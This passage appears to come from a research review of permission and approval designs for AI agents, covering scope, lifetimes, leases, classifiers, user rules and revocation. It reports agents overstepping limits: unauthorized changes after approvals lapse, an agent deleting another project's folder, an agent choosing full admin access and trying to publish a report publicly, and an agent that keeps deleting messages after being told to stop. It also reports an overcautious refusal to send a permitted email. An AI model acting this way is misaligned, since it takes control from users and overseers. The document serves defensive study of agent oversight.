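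The zero follows from the design of the test. The researchers listed in advance the exact permissions each step needed, and the system consulted this list, known as an oracle. No workflow needed the same permission twice, retried a step or changed course. A real agent might have to read the file again after changing the configuration, and a system that had already revoked the read permission would have to refuse or ask the user.

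### Ending access when its purpose ends

Without an oracle, a system needs some other sign that a permission has served its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which gives coding agents temporary access to files and withdraws it after an event that the agent can't fake. For example, an agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program starts with one source file and its tests. It requests a second file when the change requires it, and loses access to that file once the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores the agent's claims to have finished. Before the task starts, someone has to write a contract listing the files the agent may request and the events that end its access.

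To isolate the effect of withdrawing access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. Agents completed all ten test runs with both. When they later tried to read the file again, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The design almost guarantees this result, so the downsides of withdrawing access are more informative.

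On coding tasks that often required extra files, agents completed 21% of runs with only their initial permissions. Temporary grants raised this to 87% (161 of 185), compared with 97% (180 of 185) under a broader, fixed list of permissions. Some of the remaining failures happened because grants were too narrow rather than too short. In the main test on real code repositories, agents completed all 14 tasks whether or not access ended. But in a supplementary set of 42 runs, they completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Under PORTICO, access sometimes ended too early, and some agents didn't request it again.

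PORTICO removes the agent's access to a file but not its memory of having had it. This is harmless as long as a separate program enforces the limit. If an agent decides for itself what it may do, it can still treat an expired approval in its memory as a precedent.

### Working out permissions for each task

A system can also derive permissions from each new request, so that nothing carries over from earlier tasks. In *Progent* (2025), a language model can write a policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent works, which helps because an agent often discovers what it needs only partway through a task. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its policy. Parkinson and colleagues describe Progent as expanding a policy only with approval, which would reduce that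 risk but add an approval prompt.

OAuth, the standard way for a website to let a program act for a user, typically grants permission for a kind of action, such as making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that instead works out the exact actions a request implies. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. Chase receives the signed request, and its own language model translates it into a short program. Ordinary software then derives the transfer that Chase should expect. If Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed message, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. It asks the user about a payment of $301 or a payment to anyone else.

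The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth asked the user about all 634 calls. All 100 tasks ran without a prompt when the researchers had rewritten them to specify every detail, compared with 71 with the original wording. One of the vague requests was to add a new colleague to unnamed "necessary channels". "Send the notes round as usual" would also cause a prompt, because PAuth doesn't use earlier emails to fill in the recipients.

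This trade-off is worthwhile when the request is clear. Of the 100 tasks, 44 required at least three tool calls, and the user would otherwise have to approve each call to get the same protection. But the test assumes that users read the request carefully before submitting it, and every service involved can see the full text.

Enforcing limits is easier than inferring them. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the strictest credential check passed all eight prepared tests, including one for overreach and one for a stolen credential. But the researchers specified each task's permitted actions and resources themselves, so the system never had to interpret a user's request.

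In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested task-based permission limits at a fictional company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced exposure, a measure that gives dangerous permissions more weight, by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted what each task needed increased the reduction to 84.4%. That figure includes permissions the model should not have removed, and 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

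Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and at least 90% of granted permissions should be correct on average. None of the settings tested met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model.

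### Making extra privilege costly

The systems described so far limit an agent from outside. Parkinson and colleagues also want the agent to consider privilege while it plans, an idea they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a few permissions and can lease more for a limited time. Each lease uses part of a budget that refills steadily, and the agent can see how much each option would use before choosing.

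More powerful permissions cost more per minute and have shorter maximum leases. In the researchers' example, an agent may hold permission to read a repository for 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20. The price also rises as the agent repeats requests and as it approaches a forbidden combination, such as exposure to untrusted text together with access to private data and a way to send it out.

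In a short simulation, a coding agent has to fix a program that no longer builds. It leases read access for six minutes to find the problem, then adds write access for six minutes to fix it, and returns both. These leases cost 93 units, whereas leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The researchers chose the simulation's values for illustration, and it doesn't show whether real agents would respond to such prices.

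The budget limits an agent even if the agent ignores the prices. An agent that starts with 600 units and gains five more each minute could spend at most 900 in the first hour, unless the owner added more. But a low total doesn't prevent serious harm, so the researchers would forbid actions that can't be undone, or require approval for each one.

Their proposal also gives past behavior a limited role. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. The owner decides, because frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe. An owner who accepts one reasonable suggestion after another could still grant too much.

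### Reusing approvals within a boundary

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system for agents that use outside tools. It lets approvals carry over to later tool calls but limits what they cover. For each call, a language model identifies where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A conventional program then compares this description with the boundaries the user has already approved. The call goes ahead without a prompt only if every part of it falls within one of those boundaries.

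Otherwise, the user chooses how far the new approval should extend. If the agent tries to search a file in the sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that file or in the whole folder. If the user chooses the folder, further searches there don't trigger a prompt, but an attempt to search the home folder or delete a price list does. Users can also write prohibitions in plain English, and these override any approval.

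ConLeash keeps a fixed baseline, because a call that passes without a prompt doesn't widen the boundary. If the meeting-notes assistant had approval to send notes to the colleague, its first email to the client would still trigger a prompt, no matter how many times it had emailed the colleague.

In a 16-person study of ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls went ahead without a prompt because an earlier boundary covered them. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the entire tool, but each ConLeash approval covered less. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The study included only a few short tasks, so it can't show whether people chose suitable boundaries or would keep widening them over several months.

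Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers used its boundaries to decide which calls exceeded approval, while auto mode checks for dangerous actions. They don't report how many of the 291 calls the developers would have refused. Asking the developers about all 291 would have meant a prompt for about one in five of the 1,435 calls in the sessions.

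ConLeash can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so it does little about an approval that was right when the user gave it but no longer is.

### Checking again when the action takes effect

An approval can also become invalid in the short time between a check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories (public notices about flaws) for three agent products. All the flaws had since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, a user approved a command on the screen, but the product ran it with extra arguments that the screen didn't show. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts it was based on had changed. In one, the user approved running a script, and the agent could still run it after its contents had changed.

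Of the 17 advisories, 12 describe failures of scope and five describe failures of lifetime. They don't show how common either problem is, because 13 of them concern one product and the selection rules excluded several other kinds of flaw.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change should check the approval and make the change in one indivisible operation, so the approval can't lapse in between. The service must find one valid approval that covers the exact action, and can't combine parts of several. Otherwise, an approval to send the client the notes and another to send the colleague the spreadsheet might together seem to permit sending the client the spreadsheet.

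In one test, five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval was valid. Partway through, the approval ended or a fact it relied on changed. When the models were not told, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they were told, GPT-5.6 Sol did so once and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did, but a smaller Qwen model still did so 15 times. Notifying agents helps, but an approval may end after the agent last looks, so the service has to check it too. In the test, the service's check stopped every unauthorized change, as it was designed to.

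The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. Refusals disrupt the work more. Each model had 42 runs in which it could have corrected the problem and finished with proper authority, but did so in only 9 to 30, depending on the model. A strict check can also refuse harmless actions. For example, an approval that applies to one version of a support ticket becomes invalid after any edit, even to an unrelated field.

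A check just before an action runs can confirm only that an approval exists and covers the action. It would block an action that relied on an inferred permission, because nobody issued an approval, but it would let through anything covered by an allow rule that was too broad from the start.

### The return of prompts

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, matching stored approvals more narrowly reduced their misuse. Preventing approvals from being reused across tasks eliminated the misuse, but users then had to approve the same actions again in every task.

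Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a day and each needs the same three permissions. The user answers three prompts in total if approvals never expire, but 60 a day if approvals end with each task. People who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them, so a strict limit could protect the user less than a longer approval that the user has considered carefully.

Short lifetimes make the most sense for actions that could do serious harm. Permission to read a project's public documentation could last for months, while permission to publish a new version of the project could end after one use. Where possible, one approval should cover a whole task, as with PAuth, so that permissions can end with the task without requiring a prompt for every call.

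The user could allow the meeting-notes assistant to send notes only to the colleague and only until the project ends, without restricting the text of the notes. The assistant would then not need to ask for approval each week.

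## What other safeguards are there, and how do they compare?

Limiting an approval's scope and lifetime doesn't stop an agent from inferring a permission that no approval covers. The meeting-notes assistant emailed the client on its own judgment, then treated that email as grounds for sending the spreadsheet. Some safeguards would stop the agent from treating such an email as a precedent. Others forbid certain actions whatever the record contains, and still others help the user find and correct what the agent has inferred.

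### Counting only human decisions

An agent can't confirm its own guesses if only explicit human decisions count as precedents. The client email would stay in the sent folder, but the assistant couldn't use it as evidence of permission. The drawback is that the assistant has to ask permission for each new kind of action.

Some research systems already work roughly this way. Michael and Roesner describe two, IsolateGPT and GAAP, which turn each decision a user makes at a prompt into a policy update and then apply the policy mechanically to later requests.

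The closest test is the self-confirmation experiment by Cerruti and colleagues. Without the agent's own log, the models created far fewer unfounded permissions and carried out more legitimate actions, though the test was short and used invented cases.

An agent still needs to know what it has done, if only to avoid sending the same notes twice. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in an agent's summaries to the evidence behind it, and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. The agent could then use the sent folder to confirm that the client received last week's notes, but not to conclude that the client may receive this week's. They argue for this design but don't test it.

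Even when an assistant always asks, the user's approvals can also add up to authority that nobody chose to give it, if each request goes only slightly beyond the last one approved. A user as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were late in their sessions could easily approve ten such requests in a row. A prompt could make the change easier to see by comparing the new action with the user's original decision. For the spreadsheet email, it would show both a new recipient and an attachment.

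### Learning refusals but not permissions

An agent could learn from refusals on its own but require explicit permission before doing anything new. The main argument is that a refusal is much stronger evidence of what a user wants than an approval. Wrongly inferring a restriction also does less harm than wrongly inferring a permission, since an agent that is too cautious usually causes an unnecessary prompt.

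Learned refusals can accumulate too. A user who refuses an email because it contains a typo doesn't want the assistant to stop emailing that person. The assistant should therefore usually respond to a learned refusal by asking the user before it acts, and should block an action permanently only when the user explicitly tells it to.

Michael and Roesner saw this kind of excess caution in ChatGPT. They asked it to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", which are common in prompt injection attacks, and it refused on safety grounds. They consider the refusal less risky than Claude's automatic approval of an email draft, but it still took a decision away from the user.

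A system can also infer a permission and ask a person to grant it. *AC4A* (2026) presents an access-control system that infers which permissions a request or plan needs. Users can review and change each permission before the system adds it. If the system denies an action, a dashboard shows which permission is missing. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to one person, the system could propose an allow rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. Both designs let the user decide instead of silently inferring permission, but the user may approve the suggestion without much thought.

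### Finding a plan that needs no new permission

An agent has less reason to stretch its permissions if it looks for another way to do the task first. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on planning. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and *G* the permissions the agent currently has. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one where

*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

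so that every permission the plan requires is already in *G*.

In one example, an agent has to prepare a report. It can process approved records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If the local plan is good enough, the task requires none of the second plan's extra permissions, even if that plan needs all of them. If no adequate plan fits within its existing permissions, the agent can request a specific new one or propose a more modest result.

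This works only if such plans exist and the agent looks for them. Agents in the stress test by Cao and colleagues often had an alternative to overreach, but the test didn't show whether looking for one first would have changed their behavior.

### Asking when the system is unsure

A system can prompt the user whenever its confidence is low. Wu and colleagues got more accurate predictions this way, but the user had to make about three quarters of the decisions.

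Yan tested a smaller version of this safeguard in a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of tools that caused an unnecessary interruption from 4% to 7%.

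The improvement was small because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Only three of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yet when Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs.

Confidence is an even less reliable guide if an agent learns from its own actions, because the agent's confidence can then rise without the user deciding anything new.

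### Limits that no precedent can override

Some actions are harmful enough that no history of approvals should permit them. Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve certain actions, including data exfiltration, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to send such data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when an employee asks for the action.

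Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules for a similar reason, since a single old approval could otherwise let an agent skip the classifier.

In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked both actions. These cases show that the classifier can stop a sudden expansion of access, but the company selected them as successes, so they don't show how often the classifier fails.

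Both limits apply only in auto mode. When Anthropic published its figures in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The ban on exfiltration also depends on a model recognizing exfiltration when it happens. Emailing a spreadsheet to a client may be a leak or an ordinary part of a project, depending on what the client is entitled to see.

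Conventional software can enforce a limit more predictably than a model can, if it has the right information. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposed action against fixed rules before the action takes effect. In one test, a model that had to decide on loans within a mandate obeyed the limit when its instructions included the mandate. Without that instruction, in a corrected version of the test, the model approved six loans outside the mandate, all of which the software blocked. Three of the six approvals involved no hostile text.

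In two further tests, a stand-in approved every loan, but the software applied a limit that no argument could change. It refused 20 loans in one test and 21 in the other that the agent had declared to be over the limit. It paid another four and three, respectively, because the declarations understated the requests.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. A company could forbid an agent to have permission to read project files and to email outsiders at the same time. That rule would have stopped the spreadsheet email, but would also stop an employee's assistant from sending a client a file the client had paid for.

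### Rules written by users

Users could also set limits in advance instead of deciding when prompted. In August 2026, Yan compared this with two other designs in the study of 113 people who supervised an imaginary assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed each action first and passed some on to the group. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

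| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than model review. The difference from model review was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

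The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants who set rules also accepted more of the overreach they were prompted about, at 66.8% compared with 40.3% among those asked to approve every action and 46.1% in the model-review group. Part of this gap could arise because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that participants disliked. But that can't explain why more overreach went ahead overall, since the blocked actions count toward the total. People may have relaxed because they had already set some rules, though the study didn't test this.

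Choosing "ask" was understandable, because a "never" rule on spending would have stopped the assistant from booking an airport ride the user wanted, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. For private information, however, every action in the test was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any necessary ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, since they didn't know what the assistant would do later.

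The result applies to four broad categories and a simulated day, and more specific rules might work better. A rule such as "Never send files to clients" would have settled the spreadsheet email in advance without affecting the colleague's notes. The study also provides little evidence on whether a model can block overreach alone, because the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants. Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their protection, because those with written rules felt no less in control than the others.

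### Seeing and revoking inferred permissions

Users can't correct an inferred permission unless they know it exists. An agent could keep a list, visible to users, of the permissions it is acting on and the source of each. The meeting-notes assistant's list might include "May email notes to the client", followed by "Based on: my own email of last week". The user would see at once that no person had granted that permission.

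A list of permissions doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Android 12 introduced a dashboard that shows which permissions a phone's apps have, yet *PermWatch* reports that an earlier study of 132 people found low awareness of their current permissions. Access reviews also have a discouraging record, even when managers must complete them. Putting permissions with no human source first on the list would at least make the review shorter.

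Removing an entry may also have less effect than the user expects. In *AC4A*, two permissions can cover the same information, so access may continue until the user finds and removes both. If the permission was inferred, the agent would also need to delete any notes or summaries that repeat it, or it might infer the permission again.

Revocation can't undo some effects. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can block future reading of a file but can't recall information someone has already received. If the user removes the assistant's permission to email the client, for example, the client still has the spreadsheet. Revocation also may not cancel a request that another service has started to process.

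Salerno and colleagues found that users care whether an action can be undone and whether they can work out afterward what happened. A reliable record helps with the second. *Janus* writes a signed log entry before each action it controls takes effect, and ties every approval to the exact proposal the approver saw. An auditor can then check whose authority the agent used, but not whether that person considered the proposal.

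### Rules given to the model

Developers also tell their models how to interpret approvals. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) lists "Expanding permissions to systems or data" among the side effects a model should minimize. In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget, a particular travel account and a 24-hour deadline, then asks the user to confirm. An approval with those details would be hard to mistake for permission to book the next trip.

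The same document treats text that a tool returns as having "no authority by default". By that standard, an old email in the sent folder is information and doesn't authorize the assistant to send another. But models may follow instructions in certain files that users can be presumed to endorse, such as a coding project's instruction file. An agent that wrote an inferred permission into such a file could later mistake it for the user's instruction. OpenAI also wants models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", so a model has to judge whether a question about the client is trivial.

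Anthropic addresses repeated actions more directly in its guidance that "one approval isn't a pattern". But that guidance applies to auto mode's classifier, which doesn't always follow it, and not to the model that proposes the actions.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 to guide how it develops its models from 2027. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes its aim as ensuring that humans keep "meaningful control". THE Journal (September 2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reported that models would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That would help when an agent has identified that it lacks permission, but not in the case of the meeting-notes assistant, which had inferred that it had permission.

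Written rules put no burden on users and can work well when they are specific, as the loan test showed. But nothing forces a model to follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Choosing and combining safeguards

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the loan system of the same name, presents a platform for comparing permission designs. The platform first applies any standing rules, then passes the remaining actions to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The researchers tested six assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from users could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding. But fatigue affected the results,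 and no design was best in every situation.

One of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not suit a later one. Researchers can test many designs cheaply with simulated users, but they can't learn from them how real people would react after months with an agent.

Products already combine safeguards. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent can approve or deny actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, in place of the user. The sandbox limits what the agent can do unchecked, while the reviewer reduces how often the user is asked for approval. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner examined, none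 combined a low burden on users with formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Burden on the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Reuse of an approval for a different action | The same action after circumstances change | More prompts, or more choices at each prompt | Moderate: replayed sessions and small user studies |
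| Short lifetime | Use of leftover permissions | Overreach before the approval ends | Repeated approvals and some unfinished tasks | Strong for blocking later use, weak for everyday work |
| Only human decisions as precedents | An agent confirming its own guesses | Careless human approvals | A prompt for each new kind of action | Limited: one short, indirect test |
| Learning refusals but not permissions | Growth through inference | Careless grants and excessive caution | Prompts for anything new | Mainly argument |
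| Plans within existing permissions | Avoidable expansion of access | Tasks with no adequate alternative | Low, though results may be more modest | Mainly argument |
| Asking when unsure | Some uncertain mistakes | Confident mistakes | Low to high, depending on the threshold | Moderate: tests show a clear trade-off |
| Automated review by a model | Many clearly dangerous actions | Actions that break unstated limits | Low | Strong for dangerous commands, poor results on unstated limits |
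| Limits that no precedent can override | Listed actions, whatever the agent's history | Unlisted or wrongly described actions | Occasional manual work | Limited: company incidents and small tests |
| Rules written by users | Actions under a "never" rule | Overreach the user approves under an "ask" rule | Some setup, then fewer prompts | Limited: one simulated study, with weak protection |
| List of inferred permissions, with revocation | False permissions that would otherwise persist | Entries nobody checks and harm already done | Regular review | Mainly argument; people rarely notice or remove excess access |
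| Rules given to the model | Overreach the model recognizes | Sincere misreadings and ignored instructions | Almost none | Mixed: specific limits help, but models sometimes ignore them |
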